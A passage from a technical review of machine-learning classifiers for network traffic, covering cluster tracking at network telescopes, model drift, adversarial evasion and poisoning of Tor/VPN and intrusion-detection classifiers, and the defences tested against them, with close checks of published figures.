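OL(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X|

or the share of X's senders that are now in Y. Because many senders disappear overnight, the method divides this by A(X), the share of X's senders that are still active at all.

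Suppose yesterday's cluster X had 100 senders, and 60 of them are active today: 45 in cluster Y, 10 in cluster Z and 5 in no cluster. Then OL(X, Y) is 0.45, A(X) is 0.60, and their ratio is 0.75. Huang and colleagues set the threshold for a strong match at 0.65, so X has survived as Y, provided that no other old cluster matches Y strongly. If 30 of the 60 were in Y and 25 in Z, the ratios would be 0.50 and 0.42. Neither is a strong match, but both exceed the lower threshold of 0.3, so X would have split. If only 20 of the 100 senders were active, X would count as inactive.

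A cluster without a strong match from the day before has "emerged", and is then compared with clusters from all earlier days. If no earlier cluster has at least 65% of its senders in the new one, the new cluster is a novelty, which an analyst should examine.

Huang and colleagues matched 60–70% of each day's clusters with earlier ones, which left 10–20 new clusters a day to examine instead of 8,000 senders. From one day to the next, 85% of the clusters with a known label and 72% of the unlabelled ones survived. Of the 242 new clusters over the 20 days, 115 had a known group as their most common label, so an analyst could have explained many of them quickly.

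The search through earlier days probably counts too many clusters as new. It does not divide by A(X), so it requires 65% of all the old cluster's senders, including those that have gone offline, to be in the new one. If a group of 100 machines was last active two weeks ago and 30 of them return in the same cluster, the overlap is 0.30 and the cluster counts as new. This could happen often, because 80% of active senders appear on only one or two days.

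DANTE recognises returning clusters by their behaviour. When a cluster first appears, DANTE trains a small classifier for it and stores the classifier. When a later cluster appears, each stored classifier estimates the probability that each sender in it belongs to the original cluster. If the average probability is above a threshold, DANTE treats the later cluster as a return of the original. It can therefore recognise a group that comes back under new addresses, but not one that behaves very differently. Cohen and colleagues note that the patterns may change slightly after a while.

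### Models that retrain and models left alone

The claim that a model stays accurate despite drift if its operator retrains it every day needs different evidence from the claim that it stays accurate if left unchanged.

The evidence from telescopes supports the first claim, at least over weeks. i-DarkVec reached its 97% accuracy with daily updates. The cross-network experiment also used models rebuilt daily, and its scores were stable on ten further days. Gioacchini and colleagues describe i-DarkVec as "robust to traffic changes", which is fair for a system that updates itself. Without updates, it could not have labelled the roughly 2,000 active senders that appear for the first time each day.

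There seems to be no published test of the second claim on telescope data. None of the telescope studies described so far trained a classifier once, left it unchanged for months and scored it on fresh labels. DANTE's stored classifiers come closest, but without ground truth their error rates can't be compared over time. The study from Milan applied a model to telescope traffic after training it on another dataset of attacks and normal connections. The model transferred poorly because it was built for two-way connections, not because of its age. A proper test would need a classifier that uses behaviour instead of addresses. Koursiounis's two recordings, eight months apart, would be enough for a first attempt.

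Measurements of drift cannot show whether a classifier is still accurate. Soukup, Plný and colleagues (2025) warn in *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* that trained traffic models may degrade soon after deployment. But APNIC's *Reliable IoT network traffic inference* (2025), which examined connections from four kinds of household device between 2020 and 2023, found that a change in traffic does not always lower accuracy. For example, if a classifier calls a sender "Mirai" when more than half of its packets go to Telnet, it will still label Mirai correctly after Mirai's share of Telnet packets falls from 90% to 70%. If a research scanner and a botnet swap habits, however, the overall traffic looks the same but the classifier mislabels both. Researchers would need fresh labels to notice the error, and telescopes do not provide them.

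The closest test of an untouched model uses honeypots. Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022), in *AnoShift*, worked with connections to 348 honeypots at Kyoto University from November 2006 to December 2015. They trained eleven anomaly detectors on data from 2006 to 2010 and scored them on later years without retraining. The score, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a detector ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random normal connection, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows six of the eleven:

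| Detector | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 93% | 87% | 35% |
| Local outlier factor | 92% | 79% | 35% |
| Isolation forest | 86% | 75% | 27% |
| COPOD | 86% | 54% | 50% |
| Small BERT language model | 85% | 86% | 28% |
| Autoencoder | 81% | 44% | 20% |

By 2014–2015, seven of the eleven detectors scored between 20% and 35%, and the other four scored about 50%. A score of 20% is worse than chance, because the detector consistently rates normal connections as more suspicious than attacks. The likely cause, according to Dragoi and colleagues, is that the share of connections to the internet's name system jumped from 4% in 2013 to 37% in 2014, and that attacks in those last two years resembled the normal traffic of the training years.

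The result shows that a model can fail badly if it is not updated, but not how quickly models decay in general. The BERT model did as well in 2011–2013 as on data from its training years, while the autoencoder was already below 50%. All the scores come from one university network with one very large shift. Honeypots also reply to incoming connections, so the detectors could use details such as connection length and the number of bytes in each direction, which a telescope does not record.

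## Simulated attacks on classifiers of Tor and VPN traffic

The study that others usually cite on attacks against "darknet" classifiers is *Darknet Traffic Classification and Adversarial Attacks* by Rust-Nguyen and Stamp (2022). They disguised one class of traffic at a time, and their best classifier then recognised almost none of the disguised traffic. That classifier sorted Tor and VPN connections, not the unsolicited traffic that network telescopes collect.

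*Darknet traffic classification and adversarial attacks using machine learning* (Rust-Nguyen, Sharma and Stamp, 2023) is the journal version of the 2022 paper and compares more types of classifier. Its abstract is more cautious, describing the best classifier as "degraded" by the attacks, where the 2022 abstract used the word "defeat".

### A dataset of staged connections

Both versions use the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CIC-Darknet2020*, which has 158,659 flows according to Rust-Nguyen and Stamp. The institute merged two of its own datasets from 2016, both of which its researchers had recorded in staged sessions. None of the flows came from a network telescope, although the dataset's web page begins by defining one and then introduces Tor and VPN applications as "the real representative of darknet traffic".

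For its *VPN-nonVPN dataset (ISCXVPN2016)*, the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity created accounts for two users, Alice and Bob, on services such as Skype and Facebook, and recorded one regular session and one over a VPN. For its *Tor-nonTor dataset (ISCXTor2016)*, three users browsed the web and two others handled chat, mail and file transfer. The non-Tor traffic in this dataset came from the earlier VPN project.

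The sessions are ten years old, but researchers still use them. York University's *Encrypted Traffic Dataset (BCCC-DarkNet-2025)* combines CIC-Darknet2020 with another dataset from 2020.

The class sizes in the 2022 paper add up to only about 141,500 flows. Rust-Nguyen and Stamp removed rows with missing values, which may explain the difference, although Saleem and colleagues give 141,530 as the size of the dataset itself. Tor accounts for 1,393 of the flows, or 1%. Saleem and colleagues print 13,933, but that must be a typo, because their total is correct only with 1,393.

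### What the classifier learned

The best classifier was a random forest, which trains many decision trees on random samples of the data and takes a majority vote. Its F1 score was 0.998 for traffic type (Tor, non-Tor, VPN or non-VPN) and 0.922 for application (audio streaming, browsing, chat, email, file transfer, peer-to-peer, video streaming or internet calls).

The 0.998 score is suspiciously high. "Non-Tor" and "non-VPN" are both ordinary traffic from the same project, so a classifier that looked only for signs of Tor or a VPN could not separate them. If the forest had labelled all ordinary traffic "non-Tor", it would have got about 17% of the flows wrong, so it must have found some other difference. The two sets may contain different mixes of applications, or the forest may have recognised particular recording sessions.

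Rust-Nguyen and Stamp kept the source and destination addresses, which they note earlier studies of this dataset had removed, and gave each of the four numbers in an address its own column. In preliminary tests, the classifiers did better with these columns, though the paper does not give the size of the gain. The forest's application score was 3.2 points above the best earlier result, and some of that lead may come from the addresses. Because so few people generated the traffic, an address can reveal who was doing what that day, but it would be of no use on another network with other users.

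The averages also show little about performance on Tor, the smallest class. The application F1 almost equals the accuracy of 92.3%, which suggests that the researchers weighted F1 by class size. If so, a model that missed every Tor flow could still score about 0.985 on traffic type. The forest scored 0.998, but it could still have misclassified up to one Tor flow in five.

### Disguising traffic after training

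Rust-Nguyen and Stamp attacked the forest that classified traffic by application. They disguised three classes, one at a time: audio streaming as peer-to-peer traffic (the two classes that differed most), email as internet calls (the two most alike), and chat as email (the two that the forest confused most often).

In the first scenario, the attacker starts disguising traffic after the defender has trained the model, which is evasion in the strict sense. In the second, which is poisoning, the attacker has disguised every example of one class in the training data, but the traffic to be classified is undisguised. The table gives the share of the disguised class that the forest recognised and its overall accuracy on all eight classes.

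| | Audio recognised | Overall | Chat recognised | Overall | Email recognised | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.907 | 92.3% | 0.846 | 92.3% | 0.821 | 92.3% |
| Test data disguised | 0.100 | 80.8% | 0.006 | 85.4% | 0.000 | 88.7% |
| Training data poisoned | 0.000 | 82.0% | 0.000 | 86.5% | 0.000 | 89.4% |

Overall accuracy fell much less than class accuracy because each attack affected only one class. If the model and all the other flows stay the same, then

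fall in overall accuracy = share of flows in the class × fall in class accuracy

Email makes up 4.3% of the flows, so overall accuracy falls by 4.3% × 0.821, or 3.6 points, from 92.3% to 88.7%. An operator who watched only overall accuracy could mistake this for ordinary drift, even though the forest no longer classified any email flows correctly. Peer-to-peer traffic makes up 34% of the dataset, so hiding that class could have lowered accuracy by over 30 points.

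The formula also works for chat, to within 0.1 points. For audio it gives 82.0%, but the paper has 80.8%. A class accuracy of 0.010 instead of 0.100 would fit the paper's percentage, so the published figure may contain a misplaced digit.

The disguises were better at hiding a class of traffic than at imitating the intended one. The forest classified most of the disguised audio as video streaming and most of the disguised email as chat, instead of the peer-to-peer traffic and internet calls that the researchers had aimed for. In this dataset, audio and video both come from YouTube and Vimeo, so an operator who restricts streaming would still have caught most of the disguised audio. The researchers' example of a motive is somebody who pirates films over a peer-to-peer network and disguises the traffic as internet calls, but they did not test that case.

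### Poisoning and retraining

The result of the second scenario is almost guaranteed, because the attack leaves the training data with no genuine example of the poisoned class for the forest to learn from. Rust-Nguyen and Stamp suggest that an attacker could do this by planting malware in the defender's database or by intercepting the recorded traffic. An attacker with that much access is already inside the defender's systems. The experiment does not show what happens if the attacker can corrupt only a few examples.

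Overall accuracy was slightly higher after poisoning than after evasion. The forest never predicted the poisoned class, so it no longer misclassified other traffic as that class.

In the third scenario, the defender has collected some disguised flows, labelled them correctly and retrained the forest. All the class's test flows are disguised. The paper describes the disguised training flows as up to 20% of the whole training set, but audio, the largest of the three classes, makes up only 13% of the data. The percentages must therefore refer to the class's own training flows, and the flow counts in the table are based on this reading.

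| Training flows in disguise | Audio | Chat | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.998 (about 2,890 flows) | 0.993 (1,840) | 0.997 (980) |
| 2% | 0.958 (290) | 0.921 (180) | 0.120 (100) |
| 0.2% | 0.503 (30) | 0.247 (18) | 0.000 (10) |

A few hundred labelled examples were enough to undo the attack on audio, while about 100 did not help much with email. Rust-Nguyen and Stamp loosely link this to how much the two classes in each pair differ, since audio was the hardest to disguise and email the easiest. But audio also had the most training examples and email the fewest, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

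The bottom row is probably too favourable. If the forest had recognised half of the disguised audio, its overall accuracy would have been about 87%, but the paper reports 82.0%, which fits an accuracy of about 10% on audio. The overall figure for chat similarly implies an accuracy of about 6% on chat.

The retraining result also depends on someone first labelling hundreds of disguised flows correctly, by working out, for example, that a flow that looks like an internet call is really email. The researchers used the same fixed disguise in training and testing, so the result shows that a forest can learn one known disguise, but not how it would cope with an attacker who changes the disguise.

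### How close this comes to a real attack

Rust-Nguyen and Stamp call their attacks "worst-case scenarios" for the defender because they ignored the practical limits on what an attacker can change. They worked in feature space, editing the table of statistics that the model takes as input. An attack in traffic space would have to change the packets themselves and still deliver the email or play the music. The researchers sent no traffic and leave changes to live traffic for future work.

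The disguise could alter any of the 72 columns, including the addresses. A real user cannot choose the address of the mail server, and the sender of a packet with a false return address gets no reply. The researchers also derived the disguise from statistics on the whole dataset, including the flows they later tested on. A real attacker would rarely know the defender's data that well.

The columns also depend on each other in real traffic. A flow of 10 packets that average 100 bytes must total 1,000 bytes. The disguise treated every column separately, so it could produce impossible rows, such as 40 packets averaging 100 bytes but totalling 1,000 bytes. Rust-Nguyen and Stamp mention this separate treatment as a possible reason why the disguised flows often landed in the wrong class.

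The third scenario gives some evidence that the disguised rows looked unnatural. After retraining with 20% of the class disguised, the forest correctly classified 99.7% of disguised email, compared with 82.1% of genuine email before the attack. The forest apparently learned to detect the disguise itself, because if the disguise had made email look just like internet calls, the forest should still have mixed up the two after retraining.

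The researchers already had a way to test this. Earlier in the same project, they trained a neural network to generate artificial flows to enlarge the small classes, but gave up because a second network could tell the artificial flows from real ones with 99% to 100% accuracy. They do not report running the same check on the disguised flows.

The attacks also do not affect the 0.998 score for traffic type, because Rust-Nguyen and Stamp disguised only applications. They note that it may not be possible to change the features that define Tor and VPN traffic as easily. The application labels also cover ordinary connections, which make up 83% of the dataset, so a disguised email flow may not have gone through Tor or a VPN.

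The study therefore shows that a forest trained on this table fails when somebody rewrites the table freely. It does not estimate how often a person could evade a working classifier by changing real traffic. Such an estimate would require real packets, an attacker without access to the defender's data, and a check that the application still works. Newer work, such as *NetGuise* (2026), meets some of these conditions. *NetGuise* uses full packet recordings, including VPN traffic, and keeps the attacker's data separate from the flows that train the classifier.

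### Other attacks and defences

In *Adversarial Attack Optimization and Evaluation for Machine Learning-Based Dark Web Traffic Analysis* (2024), Harrison, Broome and colleagues similarly altered a dataset of dark-web traffic to confuse each of their models as much as possible, then trained and tested the models in several scenarios. Including more than one model improves on Rust-Nguyen and Stamp, who attacked only their forest. But Harrison and colleagues also edited a dataset, so their work raises the same doubt about whether real connections could behave that way.

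*Robust stacking ensemble model for darknet traffic classification under adversarial settings* (Mohanty, Haghighian Roudsari and Habibi Lashkari, 2022) concentrated on defence. Its system combines the predictions of a random forest, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a decision tree. Before flows reach these classifiers, a two-part filter detects tampered ones and cleans them up. The study used CIC-Darknet2020, a dataset Habibi Lashkari had helped to create, and tested the system against four standard attacks. Three of these usually need access to a model's inner workings, while the fourth needs only its outputs. Saleem and colleagues report that the system identified darknet traffic with 98.89% accuracy, but not whether this was with or without an attack. The difference matters because a program that called every flow ordinary would already score about 83%.

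Saleem and colleagues also describe an attack and a defence by Usama and colleagues that use a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces artificial examples and the other tries to tell them from real ones. The attack aimed to get past a general intrusion detection system while changing the traffic's characteristics as little as possible. The defence added generated examples to the training data, which made the system more resistant. Saleem and colleagues discuss the work under attacks on darknet traffic, but they do not state that Usama and colleagues used any Tor or VPN data.

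In the review's most relevant example, Karunanayake and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to distinguish traffic to onion services, which are sites that exist only inside Tor, from other Tor traffic with more than 99% accuracy. When they tested traffic modified with techniques intended to protect Tor users from surveillance, accuracy fell by more than 15% in some cases. These techniques have to leave a working connection, which freely changing values in the table does not guarantee. The loss was far smaller than the near-total failure in Rust-Nguyen and Stamp's experiment, though the classifiers in the two studies had different tasks.

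### From one anonymity network to another

A classifier can also fail on undisguised traffic if the traffic comes from a network it was not trained on. *Behavioral Information Leakage in Darknet Traffic*, from August 2026, tested this with 48,644 flows from Tor, I2P, Freenet and ZeroNet. Saleem, Islam and Islam trained a random forest on three of the networks and used it to classify flows from the fourth by service, such as browsing, chat or email. The inputs were 30 statistics on packet sizes, direction and timing.

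The table compares these results with those of forests trained and tested on the same network. All scores are macro-averaged F1. The number of services includes only those that the fourth network shares with at least one of the others, and the guessing column gives the score that random guessing would get if all services were equally common.

| Network tested | Shared services | Random guessing | Trained on the other three | Trained on the same network |
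|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freenet | 5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| I2P | 5 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Tor | 7 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| ZeroNet | 7 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

Training on other networks was no better than guessing. The services are not equally common, which lowers the guessing scores a little, but not enough to make the transfer look successful. The best result of any held-out test was 0.18, which the forest reached on Tor using only timing statistics. Training on a single other network also gave low scores, although some pairs of I2P and Freenet did somewhat better than the rest.

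Another experiment in the same paper suggests why. For one service at a time, the researchers trained a forest to tell which of two networks a flow came from. The scores ranged from 0.86, for email on I2P and Tor, to 0.98, for browsing on Freenet and ZeroNet. Chat flows on Tor apparently look very different from chat flows on I2P, so a rule that identifies chat on one network may not work on the other.

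Mismatched coordinates were the main reason for the zero in the telescope transfer test, but they cannot be the cause here because the inputs are plain traffic statistics. Saleem, Islam and Islam did not try to adapt their models, so a small number of labelled flows from the new network might still help.

The scores within a single network are also modest. The 2026 forest had a macro-averaged F1 of 0.53 when it had to name both network and service for all four networks together. An earlier study by Hu and colleagues recognised the services in the same dataset with 92.46% accuracy, but it first sorted flows by network. Accuracy and macro-averaged F1 measure different things, and the studies also used different features and models, so the scoring alone cannot explain the gap.

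All these transfer results come from one dataset and one type of classifier, and the researchers warn that other recording conditions or software versions could change them. A newer dataset, *SafeSurf Darknet 2025*, would allow a second test. *Can AI See What Is Happening Behind the Darknet?* presents its 91,404 flows from Tor, I2P, Freenet, ZeroNet and VPNs, sorted into eight activities, and its 360,358 ordinary flows. The best models separated darknet from ordinary traffic with 99.46% accuracy, identified the technology with 96.21% and the activity with 84.93%. The creators staged these sessions too, on a controlled network of physical and virtual machines, and they report no results for a technology left out of training or for disguised traffic.

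## Controlled attacks on general intrusion detectors

The attacks on classifiers of Tor and VPN traffic changed a table of statistics, not the packets themselves. Most experiments on general intrusion detectors, which separate attacks from normal connections on a working network, do the same. But some researchers have measured how much less effective an attack becomes when it has to obey the rules of real traffic, and several have tested attackers who have no access to the detector's internal workings.

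### Editing a table and changing real packets

A typical detector reads a row of statistics that a program called a flow exporter writes for each connection. An attack in feature space edits that row. An attack in traffic space is much harder because it has to send packets that make the exporter write the row the attacker wants.

One reason, as with the disguised Tor and VPN flows, is that the statistics depend on one another. *SoK* (2023), a review of 98 publications on attacks and defences in this field, gives the example of an altered flow whose shortest gap between packets is longer than its longest gap. A model might label it benign, but no real flow could have those values.

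A disguised attack also has to keep working. Some denial-of-service attacks tie up a web server by holding many connections open, but servers close connections that stay silent too long. Disguising such a flow with longer silences may therefore produce one that is possible but harmless. According to *SoK*, many studies feed altered rows into a model without checking whether usable traffic could produce them.

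Attackers also control only their own end of a connection. In *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026) sort 13 common flow statistics by whether an attacker can change them. An attacker can set three directly, and five more change as a result. The attacker cannot change the remaining five, which are the protocol, the two port numbers and two counts of what the other side sends back.

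Novo and Morla (2020), in *Flow-based detection and proxy-based evasion of encrypted malware C2 traffic*, measured how much these restrictions weaken an attack. They trained a neural network on public recordings from 2016 to 2019 to recognise encrypted traffic between malware and its controllers (command and control, or C2), then attacked it with full knowledge of the model. The table gives the share of malicious flows that the detector missed.

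| What the attacker may change | Malicious flows missed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7% |
| Any statistic, in either direction | 95.0% |
| Only the flow's duration, in either direction | 58.8% |
| Only the duration, and only upwards | 35.5% |
| The same, carried out in the recorded packets | 26.1% |

Most of the fall from 95.0% to 26.1% came from limiting the attacker to changes feasible without altering the malware's main code. Applying the changes to the packets instead of the table took off another nine points, probably because the change in timing also shifted other statistics. The detector still missed nearly ten times as many malicious flows as it did without an attack. Even the 26.1% is a laboratory figure, because Novo and Morla edited recordings and did not run altered malware on a network.

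Their detector was also impractical as it stood, because it flagged 7.3% of normal flows. On a network where one flow in 10,000 is malicious, it would raise about 750 false alarms for every true alarm. An operator would have to make it far less sensitive, and it would then miss more malware even when the malware was not disguised. The labels are imperfect too. The normal flows came from the same malware recordings and counted as normal because their certificates were not on a blacklist, so some may have been malicious.

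### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model, including its structure and parameters, and can calculate which changes to the input will affect its output most. Such attacks are useful for finding a model's weak points, but few real attackers would have that access.

In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe what the detector does. The attacker can send many variants of a flow and note which ones pass. The attacker may instead use a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute model on similar data, finding alterations that fool it, and relying on them to fool the real detector too.

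In *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025), Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini object that many black-box studies let the attacker query the network intrusion detection system (NIDS) without limit. They also doubt that attackers can often obtain the training data or build a substitute for the detector in practice.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, by Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras, is an early and much-studied example of the first approach. It is the journal version of a 2020 workshop paper. They trained three kinds of neural network on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a dataset of 16.8 million flows from a staged network, and each reached an accuracy of 98.7%. They then used five attack methods to alter 50,000 malicious flows, changing only time-based features and keeping them consistent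 with one another. The highest success rate was 35.7%.

Success rates varied widely around that average, depending on the kind of attack. Against the simplest of the three networks, the most efficient method succeeded with 99% of flows from one slow denial-of-service attack but none from a faster one. Nearly all the successes came from five of the 14 kinds of attack, some of which the detectors already recognised poorly. When Zhang and colleagues used the networks to classify flows by kind of attack, the networks labelled more than 90% of unaltered infiltration flows benign.

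A successful alteration also took an average of about 360 to 95,000 queries to the detector, depending on the method. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attacker can infer the detector's verdict from whether a reply comes back. This works if the detector blocks the traffic it flags, but not if it only alerts an analyst, because the reply then arrives either way. The researchers edited feature data and sent no packets, so they did not test this inference in practice.

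*Evading Botnet Detection* (Geiginger and Zseby, 2024) compared attacks that query the target model with attacks transferred from another model. The researchers trained two standard classifiers, a random forest and a support vector machine, on features that remain visible in encrypted traffic. On two datasets, manipulating a few basic features sharply reduced the share of botnet flows that either model detected. The researchers checked that each altered flow was plausible and still looked like the work of a bot, but they altered feature values and did not test a live botnet.

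One of the two attack methods needs only a model's verdicts, but its altered flows generally did not fool other models trained on different data. The other uses the model's gradients, which show how each input affects the output. Its altered flows did fool other models, but their values lay far outside the normal range for botnet traffic. With these two methods, an attacker without access to the detector must therefore choose between flows that generally don't fool other models and flows with abnormal values. A defender who knows what normal botnet traffic looks like might be able to spot the abnormal values.

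### Recent attacks through a substitute

Debicha and colleagues studied transfer in networks of household and industrial devices, using the public datasets BoT-IoT (2019) and ToN-IoT (2021). The detectors were a nearest-neighbour classifier, a decision tree, a random forest and XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. On unaltered traffic, precision, recall and F1 were all above 90%.

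The altered attacks often evaded the detectors. XGBoost's detection rate for distributed denial-of-service attacks fell from 100% to 14% on BoT-IoT and from 96% to 38% on ToN-IoT. Detection of backdoor traffic fell from over 90% to under 10% for all four detectors. In a further test with every pairing of substitute and detector, average detection rates ranged from 49% for the nearest-neighbour classifier to 64% for XGBoost.

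These results come from a setting that favours the attacker. Debicha and colleagues describe an outsider who imitates the victim's network using public information. In their experiment, however, attacker and defender each trained on half of the same dataset, so both used traffic from the same devices in the same laboratory. The two sides' models differed by about one percentage point at most. An attacker who had to guess which devices the victim owns would probably build a worse substitute. The study also altered flow records, within limits that protocols allow, but does not report sending any packets.

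Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, used 6.3 million flows from NF-UQ-NIDS, which merges several earlier datasets and covers 20 kinds of attack. Alatawi used eight standard methods to alter malicious flows to fool one neural network, then tested that network and 14 other detectors on them. With the altered flows in the test set, the average share of malicious flows detected fell from 87% to 67%.

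The 67% understates the damage, because more than half of the malicious flows in the test were unaltered. There were 230,879 unaltered ones and 205,224 altered ones. If the detectors still caught 87% of the unaltered flows, the share of altered flows they caught was

(0.67 × 436,103 − 0.87 × 230,879) / 205,224 ≈ 0.445

so about 56% got through. Alatawi gives two different averages for this, 0.41 in the abstract and 0.56 in the results, and the calculation supports the higher one.

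By the same calculation, success rates varied widely between detectors. About 82% of the altered flows evaded the neural network they were designed to evade, and about 71% evaded a random forest. Only about 25% evaded LightGBM, which, like XGBoost, builds trees in sequence. The three most effective attack methods had median success rates between 82% and 88% across the detectors, but others transferred poorly to detectors they were not designed for.

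Alatawi states that the alterations are in feature space and the study does not show whether packets could produce them. As in the Vienna study, a method that uses gradients transferred better than one that relies on verdicts. If the Vienna finding about extreme values also holds here, the most successful alterations may be the least realistic.

### The random forest that collapsed

Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue that the most accurate detector can be the most fragile. They compared a random forest with two neural networks on ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of 1.23 million flows in 12 classes, one of them benign. One network is an LSTM, which is designed for sequences. They call the other a convolutional network, although its layers are fully connected rather than convolutional.

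The attacks on the two neural networks used full knowledge of each model. A random forest has no gradients to exploit, so it was tested on the flows designed against the so-called convolutional network. The table gives the accuracy over all 12 classes.

| Detector | No attack | Smallest change, simple method | Smallest change, stronger method | Largest change, stronger method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
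| "Convolutional" network | 99.1% | 95.5% | 85.4% | 28.7% |
| LSTM | 99.4% | 85.0% | 68.6% | 29.6% |
| Random forest | 99.98% | 26.8% | 26.9% | 28.0% |

Benign flows make up 26.9% of the test set, so a classifier that called every flow benign would have an accuracy of 26.9% and an F1, weighted by class size, of 0.11. The forest's weighted F1 after the attack was 0.12. It was probably missing almost all malicious flows, which fits the researchers' description of a catastrophic collapse.

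The cause is less certain. Raj and colleagues blame the sharp thresholds in decision trees, where a tiny change to one value can send a flow down a different branch. But the forest's 30 inputs include an identifier for each flow and the time of the recording. If each attack in the dataset ran at its own time, as is common in staged recordings, a forest could reach 99.98% largely by learning when each attack ran, and a tiny change to the time would then ruin its performance. The tree-based XGBoost and LightGBM held up best in the other two studies, so the problem is not common to all tree-based models.

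The accuracy figures also include errors other than evasion, because the experiment altered all test flows, including the benign ones, and counted any wrong class as an error. A port scan that the detector mistakes for another kind of scan lowers the score but still sets off an alarm. Raj and colleagues admit that their methods produce "broken network packet samples". They recommend using the so-called convolutional network in production, but their evidence comes from edits to one tabular dataset, and they tested no defences.

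### How well the defences work

Three kinds of defence recur in these studies. Adversarial training adds altered flows to the training data so that the model learns to recognise them. An ensemble combines several models, in the hope that an alteration will not fool them all. The third defence tries to detect altered inputs by checking for signs of tampering in a single flow or in a series of similar ones.

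The table shows the share of altered attacks that evaded detection with and without a defence. The attacks and data differ between studies, so only the two figures within a row can be compared.

| Defence | Study | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three networks that must all call a flow benign | Zhang and colleagues | 27% | 11% |
| Nine models combined in three ways | Alatawi | 56% | 52–60% |
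| Adversarial training of single models | Alatawi | 56% | 25% |
| Adversarially trained ensemble | Alatawi | 56% | 3% |
| Filter that looks for altered flows | Debicha and colleagues | 46% | 31% |

The two plain ensembles gave opposite results, and their voting rules may explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues' ensemble raised an alarm if any of its three networks flagged a flow. Alatawi's simplest version used a majority vote, so an alteration only had to fool most of the models. If three networks each missed 27% of altered flows independently, all three would miss only 2% (0.27³). The actual figure was 11%, which suggests that the networks share weaknesses, although the attacker could also adapt to the ensemble.

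Zhang and colleagues then retrained their networks on altered flows. Attacks succeeded less often on average, but one method's success rate against one of the networks rose by 12.5 points. Of the altered flows that had evaded the ensemble, 82% also evaded the retrained version.

These defences increase false alarms. Attacks make up 16.3% of the flows in that dataset, so the published precision and recall imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.6% for the simplest single network and 1.1% for the retrained ensemble. On a network with a million legitimate flows a day, the ensemble would raise roughly 5,000 more false alarms a day than the single network.

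The third defence by Zhang and colleagues detects an attacker's queries by comparing recent flows from each address and flagging any address that sends too many similar ones. They report that the three defences together brought detection close to 100% for most kinds of malicious traffic. However, query detection cannot stop a transfer attack, because the attacker experiments only on a substitute model.

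Alatawi's 3% is the most impressive figure in the table. The defended system was trained on flows altered by the same eight methods later used to test it, and it treated altered attacks as a separate class. It stopped seven methods completely and the eighth in 73% of cases. A second model could tell which of the eight methods had altered a flow, with 97% accuracy, so the methods must leave recognisable traces. Some of these traces may be impossible combinations of values, which would not occur in an attack that used real packets. Like the retraining experiment on Tor and VPN traffic, the result shows that a detector can learn to recognise disguises included in its training, but not that it would recognise new ones.

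In their malware study, Novo and Morla tested detectors on altered flows, including kinds of alteration absent from training. Detectors retrained on one kind of alteration missed few flows altered in the same way; one retrained on changes of duration missed 1.5%. When the attack used a different alteration from the one in training, detectors missed more than 90% of flows in some combinations. They concluded that no single detector or attack was best in all cases.

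The filter by Debicha and colleagues consists of 13 small detectors, one for each flow statistic, with votes weighted by reliability. It raised the average detection rate from 54% to 69%. The researchers describe this 15-point gain as more than 20%, which is true only in relative terms. With one of the two ways of combining the votes, detection fell from 50% to 39% in one pairing. A filter in front of an unchanged detector should not be able to lower detection, so the two test runs must have differed in some other way. The results include no false-alarm rate for the filter. Classification takes about 2.3 times as long with it.

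Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, combined all three ideas. An ensemble trained partly on altered flows classifies each flow first. An autoencoder trained to reconstruct benign traffic then checks the flows the ensemble classifies as benign and flags those it reconstructs poorly. On NSL-KDD, this system had the highest F1 of the eight models under both attacks in the study, 77% and 89%. On UNSW-NB15, an undefended nearest-neighbour classifier did better under both attacks (82% and 83%, against 80% and 78%) and on unaltered traffic (81% against 74%).

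The weak result on unaltered traffic may come from the autoencoder's alarm threshold, which is the 95th percentile of the reconstruction errors on a validation set. If that set contains only benign flows, as the autoencoder's training data do, the second layer will flag about 5% of harmless flows. The results on altered and unaltered traffic are also hard to compare. The undefended nearest-neighbour classifier scored 77% on unaltered NSL-KDD flows and 84% under one of the attacks, so the test sets must differ in more than the alterations.

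The benchmarks in these studies are old. NSL-KDD is a cleaned-up version of a dataset based on simulated traffic from 1998, long before household devices formed botnets, and UNSW-NB15 dates from 2015. Alatawi describes the traffic in NF-UQ-NIDS as recent, but the collection was presented in December 2020 and its parts are older. ACI-IoT-2023 is the newest, but Raj and colleagues used it without testing a defence, so none of the defence figures in this section comes from traffic recorded after 2021.

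### Whether the results apply to telescopes

None of these studies attacked a telescope classifier, so how far their results apply to one has to be inferred from how the two kinds of system work.

The success rates of these attacks do not apply directly to telescope traffic. An attack on a general detector succeeds when the detector labels a malicious flow as normal, and a telescope has no normal class. The nearest equivalent would be a bot that the classifier mislabels as a research scanner or leaves among the unknown senders. This would give the telescope operator a wrong picture of who is scanning, whereas a general detector that misses an attack may let an intruder in.

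Telescopes also record much less about each connection. Of the 13 statistics that Debicha and colleagues list, three describe the other side's replies and would always be zero at a telescope. Three more are totals for both directions, which would equal the sender's own figures. The sender determines the remaining seven. On a working network, an attacker cannot control the replies, so without them a telescope classifier has, in principle, fewer features that the attacker cannot change. But many connections at a telescope consist of a single packet or a few repeated ones, which leaves little to disguise within a flow.

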